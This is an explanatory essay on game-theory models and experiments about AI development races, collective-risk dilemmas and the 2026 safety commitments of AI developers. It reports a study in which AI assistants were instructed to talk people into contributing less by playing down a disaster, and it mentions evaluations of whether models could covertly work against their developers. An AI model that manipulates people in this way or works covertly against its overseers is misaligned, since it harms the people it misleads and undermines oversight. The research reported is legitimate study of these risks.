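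Sharing the prize reduces this temptation. In Tan's formula, if the follower is sure to receive half of the prize, leading is never better than following, however large the prize is. If the guaranteed share is less than half, leading can still be better, but only for a larger prize than it would take without sharing. A penalty that falls only on the state that deploys unsafely also works, because the follower doesn't bear it and so it doesn't cancel out when a state compares leading with following. Tan calculates that the penalty must be twice one state's loss from the catastrophe to make a state deploy only when the two states together would gain. He concedes that nobody could post such a sum as security against human extinction.

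All of these models have two main players, and it is unclear how well restraint holds with more. Tan expects the loss to cancel in the same way among any number of rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed and raises the risk that AGI ends in doom. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about rational firms that can see one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, the first firm to stop knows that the others will notice, the second knows the same about those that remain, and so on until the last firm has no reason to continue. This reasoning fails if the others know that one developer would never stop, whatever it saw, because their own restraint would no longer prevent the disaster. They would then be back in the race that Tan describes.

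## How do people and language models play AI development games?

Two studies from 2026 ran a race like those in the models, one with people and the other with language models. People worked unsafely more than half the time and barely responded when the risk of losing everything rose from 60 to 90 per cent. The language models ranged from mostly careful to mostly careless. In both games an accident harms only the company that has it, so neither study tests a collective-risk dilemma.

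### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished. Each played a technology company racing against one other participant.

In every round, the two companies choose at the same time between safe development, which moves a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves it one and a half steps. If both work safely, each earns 1 unit that round. If both work unsafely, each earns 2. If they differ, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds. The company that has gone further wins a prize of 100 units, worth £2, or the two split it if they are level.

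As in the 2019 race model, a company's risk of a setback that wipes out its earnings grows with the share of rounds in which it works unsafely. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Only a company that wins or ties can have a setback, so one that finishes behind keeps its income from the rounds no matter how often it worked unsafely.

### When safety pays

Two companies that always work safely each expect half the prize, 50, plus nine rounds at 1 unit, or 59 in total. Two that always work unsafely each expect 50 plus nine rounds at 2 units, or 68, if they avoid a setback, so their expected payoff is 68 × (1 − p), where p is the maximum risk. The two payoffs are equal when p is about 13 per cent, and above that both companies do better if both are safe.

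The table gives the expected payoffs when each company sticks to one policy throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 per cent risk, working unsafely earns a company more whatever its rival does, and the pair loses nothing by it. At 60 and 90 per cent, a company does best by matching its rival, so the game has two stable outcomes, one where both work safely and one where both work unsafely. The table implies that at 60 per cent, a company should work safely only if it thinks its rival is at least 68 per cent likely to do the same. At 90 per cent, a 3 per cent chance is enough. Players who reasoned this way would be much more careful at 90 per cent than at 60.

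A company that can change course needs only one unsafe round to beat a rival that always works safely, winning by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that round carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and raises the company's expected payoff from about 59 to about 99. Always working safely is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Among the four policies that Fernández Domingos and Han compare, the only equilibrium at 90 per cent is to start safely and then copy the rival's previous move.

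That result is partly due to an odd feature of the rules. A copier that meets an always-unsafe rival finishes half a step behind, so it loses the prize but cannot have a setback. It keeps about 17 units, while a company that tied with the same rival would expect 7. Losing is therefore better than tying when the risk is high enough.

### What people did

After the first round, participants worked unsafely 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a winner who worked unsafely at that average rate would have had about a one-in-two chance of losing everything.

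In a comparison they had planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. People's attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played either.

The gap between the 10 per cent group and the others is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the evidence for it is weaker than that result suggests. The researchers added that group after seeing how the first participants had behaved, and 67 of its 97 participants were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 per cent group. The level of risk had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

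In the climate experiments, a higher risk did bring more cooperation. This experiment cannot show whether competition kept participants from responding to the danger, because every participant had a rival. It needed a comparison group that developed the same technology, with the same risks, without a rival.

### Does falling behind make people careless?

The researchers found nothing in their planned comparisons, so they looked for patterns in how each race unfolded. The strongest pattern was imitation, as the odds that a player worked unsafely were more than twice as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. This resembles the copying strategy in race models, and it suggests that one careless company can lead another to be careless too.

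The effect in the paper's title is less certain. If both companies had worked safely in the previous round, a player's odds of working unsafely were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis also included each player's first choice. Among players who had just worked unsafely, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to do so again. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these analyses were exploratory and that the associations should not be read as causal.

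Any carelessness among players who trailed also has a simpler explanation than fear. Under the rules, a player too far behind to catch up could not have a setback, and earned more in every round by working unsafely. A trailing AI company would not have this reason to cut corners, since its systems can fail whether or not it is winning.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the two-company game and had seven language models play it. They compared 60 records of play from each model with the records of 340 people from the earlier experiment, using the first five rounds of each race.

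| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The models also responded to risk differently. GPT-5-nano worked unsafely in 12 to 15 per cent of rounds at every risk level. Gemini-3-Flash always worked unsafely at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, but did so in 72 per cent of rounds at 60 per cent and 54 per cent at 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 made almost only unsafe choices at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest. Its overall rate of one third suggests that it mostly worked safely at 60 per cent too. If so, it tended to make the better choice both below and above the 13 per cent threshold, though two players running the same model can do that without either reasoning about the other.

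People varied far more than any single model. Pham and colleagues grouped the records by similarity and found eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three of them. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, yet about half of its records matched none of the eleven. A similar average is therefore poor evidence that a model can stand in for human decision-makers.

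The rates in the table also depend on the instructions. The share of unsafe choices was 51 to 98 percentage points higher when the instructions described the company's executive as most willing to take risks rather than most cautious. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to unsafe play.

It is unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 per cent. The human participants had to pass a comprehension test before playing. The seven models had no similar check, so GPT-5-nano's caution could be a considered response to the risk or only a bias towards the word "safe".

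### Races with more than two developers

Pham and colleagues also ran races of three, four and five companies with GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. Adding companies should make safety harder, as in the 2019 race model. The two middle columns come from applying the game's payoff rules to companies that stick to one policy, and are not in the paper.

| Companies | Risk above which all do better if all are safe | Risk above which safety is the best reply to safe rivals | GPT-5-nano: unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano: unsafe choices |
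|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 51% | no matched test | no matched test |
| 3 | 20% | 69% | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 26% | 78% | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 33% | 83% | 22% | 84% |

At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a company with one safe rival should be safe too, while a company with two or more safe rivals would gain by cutting corners.

Neither model's behaviour changed consistently with the number of companies. GPT-5-nano became less careful with four companies and then somewhat more careful with five, while GPT-5.4-nano hardly changed. GPT-5.4-nano's rate looks much higher than the 54 per cent it showed against a single rival, but the study has no two-company races run under matching conditions. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. With only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It therefore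 gives no good evidence on whether having more developers makes language models less careful.

### Why these games do not test a shared catastrophe

In both games, a safe company can neither be hurt by its rival's accident nor prevent one. Neither game has a contribution threshold, no player is pivotal in averting a common loss, and no player can free-ride on another's precautions. Both papers acknowledge that their games test the race model with private setbacks. The studies are not independent of that model or of each other, since Han co-wrote the 2019 race paper and he and Fernández Domingos worked on both new studies.

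As in the 2019 race model, making the setback hit every company would change little, because a safe company that loses to an unsafe one has only about 5 units left to lose. A proper test would give players something valuable before the race, put all of it at risk, and make the possibility of disaster depend on how many companies are safe.

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no experiment, with people or with language models, that presents a collective-risk dilemma as AI development. One may exist outside the preprint literature. Fudenberg and Koh model a disaster that affects every firm, but their results are mathematical, with no experiment.

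Studies of AI agents as members of climate-type groups examine how AI systems behave in a group or how others adapt to them, not how the builders of AI treat a danger they share. Huynh and colleagues found that four of five language models paid into a climate account even when there was no risk. In the theoretical model in *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022), the other members of a group tend to contribute less when its AI agents reliably contribute.

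### Can an AI assistant talk people out of cooperating?

Playing down a danger might reduce cooperation, just as overstating it might increase cooperation. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*. They had 1,283 people play a game about flooding in groups of five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens, and the group had to contribute an average of 6 per player. A group that fell short had an 80 per cent chance of losing the tokens it had kept that round. In some groups, players made a first pledge, chatted with an AI assistant that steered them towards giving more or less, and then made a final choice.

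| Assistant | Rounds in which the group reached its target, out of 5 | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 6.3 | $0.68 |
| Urges giving more | 4.29 | 6.6 | $0.72 |
| Urges giving more, tailored to the player | 4.20 | 6.6 | $0.71 |
| Urges giving less | 2.54 | 5.6 | $0.54 |
| Urges giving less, tailored to the player | 2.04 | 5.4 | $0.49 |

The assistants that urged generosity had an effect mainly in the first round, while those that urged selfishness reduced contributions throughout the game. Players who took the selfish advice were supposed to earn more, but their groups failed so often that they earned less. Groups without an assistant had been giving only slightly more than they needed, so a drop of less than one token per player was enough to make many groups fail.

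Møller and colleagues take the difference as a sign that selfishness is easier to instil than cooperation. But the selfish assistants also suggested larger changes, typically cutting a pledge by two or three tokens, while the cooperative ones suggested adding about one.

The study provides only indirect evidence about perceived risk. The researchers instructed the selfish assistant to play down the disaster, to present low contributions as the smart choice and, with some players, to warn that others would exploit them. The effects of these messages cannot be separated in the results. Every player knew that the risk was 80 per cent, and Møller and colleagues do not report whether anyone came to believe that it was lower. AI developers have no agreed figure to check reassuring arguments against, so playing down the danger might work better on them than on these players, but testing this would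 require an experiment in which the risk itself is in dispute.

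## What do the models imply for agreements among AI developers?

LaCroix and Mohseni end their paper with five lessons for people who draft codes of AI ethics and safety. Drafters should keep the cost of cooperating low, work through small and decentralised groups, leave participation voluntary, estimate the risks accurately, and avoid putting many demands in one proposal. The first two follow from the model's condition for cooperation to spread, rm × P > c. The other three rest wholly or partly on arguments from outside the model.

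### Which lessons come from the model

Lowering the cost c always helps, because it stands alone on one side of the inequality. Drafters can lower it by making the same precautions cheaper, for example with a shared testing tool or a subsidy. They can also lower it by requiring less, but a weaker code may no longer prevent the disaster. LaCroix and Mohseni point out in a footnote that if signing costs nothing, a signature is little evidence of who will keep to the code. They cite research suggesting that costly signals encourage honesty and that groups that charge for membership deter free-riders. Drafters should therefore keep the cost of precautions low, but if joining costs too little, the agreement may attract signatories who don't intend to take those precautions.

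The advice on small groups also comes from the model, although a catastrophe that strikes every group at once removes most of their advantage.

Participation in the model is already voluntary, since every actor is free to cooperate or defect, so the model cannot be used to compare a voluntary code with a compulsory one. The third lesson adds a choice of partners, whereas the model forms groups at random. In the five-developer game, if 10 per cent of the population takes precautions and groups form at random, precautions that cost 10 save a developer only about 2.4 on average, and cooperation dies out. If developers instead pick one colleague in five for being like themselves and meet the rest at random, the average careful developer avoids about 16 more in expected losses than the average careless one, so cooperation grows. Choosing partners helps only if a careful group can escape the disaster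 on its own.

The model supports the fourth lesson only in part. Its actors respond to the risk they perceive, so drafters have good reason to care what people believe. But in the model, higher perceived risk increases cooperation whether or not the perception is accurate. Accuracy matters for other reasons, because needless precautions are wasteful and people lose trust when a warning proves exaggerated.

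The fifth lesson is that an actor is never more likely to accept a whole package of demands than to accept the demand it likes least. If an actor has a 90 per cent chance of accepting each of five demands, and the chances are independent, it has only a 59 per cent chance of accepting all five. If it would accept either all five or none, bundling leaves the chance at 90 per cent.

One could model a bundle of demands by adding up their costs. In the five-developer game, precautions are never worth more than about 19, so a demand that costs 10 can succeed, but a package of two such demands, which costs 20, cannot. This is a reason to split the package only if either demand alone would prevent the disaster. If prevention requires both, a code containing only one would cost developers 10 without preventing the disaster.

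### The UNESCO recommendation

LaCroix and Mohseni applied their lessons to the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO was preparing in 2020. A panel of 25 experts from 25 countries had written a draft and invited public comment. LaCroix and Mohseni approved of consulting both groups because experts and the public may each notice risks that the other overlooks. They advised starting with a few modest demands and strengthening them later. They argued that once a critical mass of states had joined, the benefits of joining would grow and attract others.

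In the five-developer game, a critical mass can start cooperation, but cooperation stops growing at about 76 per cent, so it does not reach everyone.

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the recommendation in November 2021. If adoption counts as cooperation, every state cooperated, although each had at most about a 6 per cent chance of being pivotal. Even a state that expected to lose everything if the effort failed should have refused to contribute more than about 6 per cent of its holdings. The most likely explanation is that adoption required almost nothing of them. The General Conference adopts a recommendation by vote, without the ratification a convention needs, and each government then decides what to do about it. Governments face the demanding choice at that later point, which LaCroix and Mohseni's example leaves out because it treats ratification as the act of cooperating.

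Much less is known about the later choice. UNESCO has helped dozens of governments assess how ready they are to apply the recommendation, by reviewing things such as their laws, institutions and technical capacity. These reviews can show that a government takes the text seriously, but not that any laboratory works differently because of it. LaCroix and Mohseni saw little reason to expect the recommendation to be much more effective than the 84 codes that came before it, and its unanimous adoption is not evidence against their view.

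### Do announcements help if nobody has to keep them?

An unenforced promise can still be useful if it helps others predict what the promiser will do. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 240 students in groups of six. It used the rules of the 2008 climate experiment's 50 per cent risk condition, including the €40 starting sum for each player and the €120 target.

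The computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it paid €2 a round for every player. In the others, it paid €4 a round for three players and nothing for the other three, so "poor" players entered the fourth round with €28 and "rich" ones with €40. The rich players represented countries that had grown rich while contributing nothing to protecting the climate. In half of the groups of each kind, players could also announce how much they planned to pay, after the third round and again after the seventh. Everyone knew these pledges were not binding.

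| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Tavoni and colleagues call the effect of the pledges dramatic, which is too strong for an experiment with ten groups in each cell. Overall, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without them, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in favour of pledges about one time in eighteen. However, groups with pledges succeeded more often in both rows, and the players had only a weak financial reason to cooperate. With equal wealth, each could keep €20 if the group succeeded through equal payments, against an average of €17 if everyone stopped paying after the third round. Poor players in the unequal groups could expect €14 either way unless the rich paid more than the poor after that round.

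Players mostly paid what they had pledged. In the last three rounds, groups with equal wealth pledged €29.60 on average and paid €30, and groups with unequal wealth pledged €32.60 and paid €31.80. Players whose payments fell further short of their pledges were less likely to be in a successful group.

In the unequal groups that reached the target, rich and poor players contributed about €20 each over the whole game. In those that failed, the rich contributed €12.83 and the poor €18.17. Rich players in successful groups already paid more in the first round they controlled, averaging €3.17 compared with €2.06 in failing groups. After the game, 90 per cent of poor players but only 62 per cent of rich ones agreed that the rich should pay more. The experimenters did not assign generosity at random, so early payments may have encouraged the other players or may just have been a sign that a group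 was cooperative. Still, these results suggest that a safety agreement is more likely to hold if the best-funded developers visibly contribute first.

These students had advantages that AI developers lack. They knew the target exactly, saw what every player had paid after each round, and could not win a prize by paying less.

### Pledges that bind only once enough others sign

An agreement can also make each signatory's duty depend on how many others sign, as treaties with a ratification threshold do. Suppose the five developers draw up a contract under which signatories take precautions only if at least three of them sign. If fewer sign, the contract lapses and nobody takes precautions. The table assumes that signatories comply with the contract.

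| Others who sign | Expected holdings if it signs | Expected holdings if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 90 | 50 |
| 3 or 4 | 90 | 100 |

With LaCroix and Mohseni's payoffs, a developer that takes precautions without a contract when too few others do can expect 40, instead of the 50 it would expect without precautions. Under the contract, a developer loses nothing by signing even if too few others sign, so the coordination barrier disappears. If each of the others signs with the same probability, signing is the better choice whenever that probability is below about 77 per cent. Without a contract, taking precautions is the better choice only when the others' probability of doing so is between 24 and 76 per cent. Nobody signing is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because no developer would be worse off for signing.

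If three of five developers are enough to prevent a disaster, an agreement that takes effect with three signatures still allows free-riding, because a developer that expects three others to sign does better by staying out. Requiring all five signatures removes this incentive, since signing is then never worse than refusing and sometimes better. However, any one developer can block the agreement. If each signs independently with a probability of 80 per cent, all five sign only about a third of the time. The threat to abandon the agreement if one developer refuses may also be hard to believe. Once four have signed, they have every reason to go ahead without the fifth, which can anticipate this when deciding whether to sign.

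That last difficulty disappears if one careless developer is enough to cause the disaster. In the earlier example, where six developers face certain ruin unless all take precautions, each would pay 10 only if it thought every other developer at least 63 per cent likely to comply. A contract that takes effect only when all six sign lets each of them sign without that confidence, as long as signing guarantees compliance. If it doesn't, each signatory must again believe that each of the other five is at least 63 per cent likely to comply, and only inspection can remove doubt about that.

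Conditional pledges are also useful in a race. In the model of Han and colleagues, two unsafe developers that slow down together each give up 25 per round from the prize, while one that slows down alone gives up 75. A developer that pledges to slow down only if its rival does would therefore give up 25 rather than 75.

### The pledges of 2026

Developers made several commitments on AI safety in 2026, most of which did not depend on what other developers did. An exception was Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities, which it rewrote in February. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

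This condition depends on the rivals' position, regardless of what they promise. It makes some sense for a company acting alone. A leader has room to wait, and in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader that holds back keeps the whole frontier safe until its rival catches up. But if two companies are level and both follow such a rule, neither has the lead that would require it to pause. A promise to pause if the other company also pauses would work in that case.

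In July the letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for an international effort, which would need governments as well as companies. It did not commit anyone to act, so there was no compliance to check.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay pledging that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access to its work from within the company. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same. Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team has six members, according to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged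 material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, and that outside experts doubted the independence of evaluators the companies choose.

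An earlier project shows how much redaction can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as the right choice. He added that the project was separate from the September pledge.

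The collective-risk model omits a problem that arises in a race, where the evidence that would reassure a rival may also help the rival catch up. Players in the model lose nothing by showing what they have contributed.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of its models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short pilots, the assessors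 can talk only to certain staff and have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging, and none of them is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. His reading is fair on the evidence he quotes, though a later phase could still close the gap.

The White House accord of 29 September had more signatories. Donald Trump signed it with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document and a light approach that the president called "self-policing". The signatories said they would adopt the controls whether or not these became law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs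 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could comply while checking different things.

In December, the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report published in the Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by then.

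In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more ambitious proposal that each laboratory adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. This resembles the pacing model, in which firms advance only as fast as safety does. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures over time, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

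Such a measure would give developers something like the common scale that climate negotiators have. It would not show where the danger threshold lies, but developers can coordinate on an agreed limit even if it is slightly too high or too low. Kaplan warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, since it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company that kept to a limit on loss alone could still make its models more capable.

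| | Who had to join | Does it depend on others? | Can outsiders see compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February policy | Anthropic | yes, on its lead over them | hardly, since the company judges both its lead and its safeguards |
| September pledges on evaluators | each company for itself | no, though OpenAI's answered Anthropic's | partly, through reports with redactions |
| White House accord | six companies | no | partly, through auditors that the companies hire |
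| "Common limits" (a proposal) | each laboratory for itself | no, on its own safety milestones | partly, if companies publish comparable figures |

None of these commitments is designed to take effect once enough other developers have accepted it, which is the condition that removes the coordination barrier. Most of them also concern inspection, which burdens a developer less than slowing down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarises METR's main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, while its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. The models would predict this from companies that want a joint slowdown but won't go first. Companies that are less worried than they sound would be expected to act the same way, so their behaviour alone cannot show which explanation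 is right.

Even a clear rule leaves room for dispute if the company that made it decides when it applies. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors). McCandlish replied to METR's findings by promising that Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stood.

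### Does an agreement need enforcement?

The argument for enforcement is that a developer can gain by breaking an agreement after everyone has signed. If all five developers take precautions and only three need to, any one of them can quietly stop and keep 100 instead of 90. In an early version of their study, *Coordinating to Protect the Global Climate* (2010), Tavoni, Dannenberg and Löschel describe free-riding and coordination failures as especially severe where no institution can monitor and punish. Amodei came to a similar view of his own industry. In a second essay, which Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he asked for laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

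The risk of a shared disaster partly enforces an agreement. If exactly three of the five developers take precautions, each of the three would expect to lose 40 by stopping, so no legal threat is needed to keep them from doing so. Tavoni and colleagues say the same of their own game, where the prospect of disaster made enforcement easier and made €120 an obvious goal. Their players kept non-binding pledges almost to the euro.

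LaCroix and Mohseni doubt that binding law would do much better than voluntary codes. They point to medicine, where guidelines often fail to change what doctors do when other incentives compete, even if the doctors agree with the guidelines. They also cite studies of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as evidence that rewards work better than punishments in such dilemmas.

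The reply is strongest when developers have no prize to win. Suppose a developer whose precautions are pivotal could gain a prize by skipping them, and a disaster would destroy the prize too. With a 50 per cent risk, it expects 90 if it complies. If it cheats, it expects half of 100 plus half of the prize, so cheating is the better choice once the prize is worth more than 80. With a prize of 200, a penalty would have to lower its expected payoff by at least 60 to deter it. The penalty would also have to come before the disaster, since nobody can collect a fine afterwards. For the same reason, the legal liability that Amodei wants to preserve can deter ordinary accidents much better than extinction.

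Law has another advantage that doesn't depend on punishment. A statute binds every developer in a country on the same day, like a conditional pledge that everybody has signed, so no company has to slow down alone. But it doesn't bind developers in other countries. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then reach powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this is an objection to a pause by one country, and that Amodei should say whether he would want one that included every relevant party.

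Enforcement also covers only what a rule specifies. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that a legislator could specify one that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He argues that a company may keep one document for the law and another that it actually uses, citing the document Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and the company's own fuller policy. An outside evaluator who can read internal records is more likely to notice such a gap than a regulator who receives only the report, provided the evaluator is free to publish their findings.
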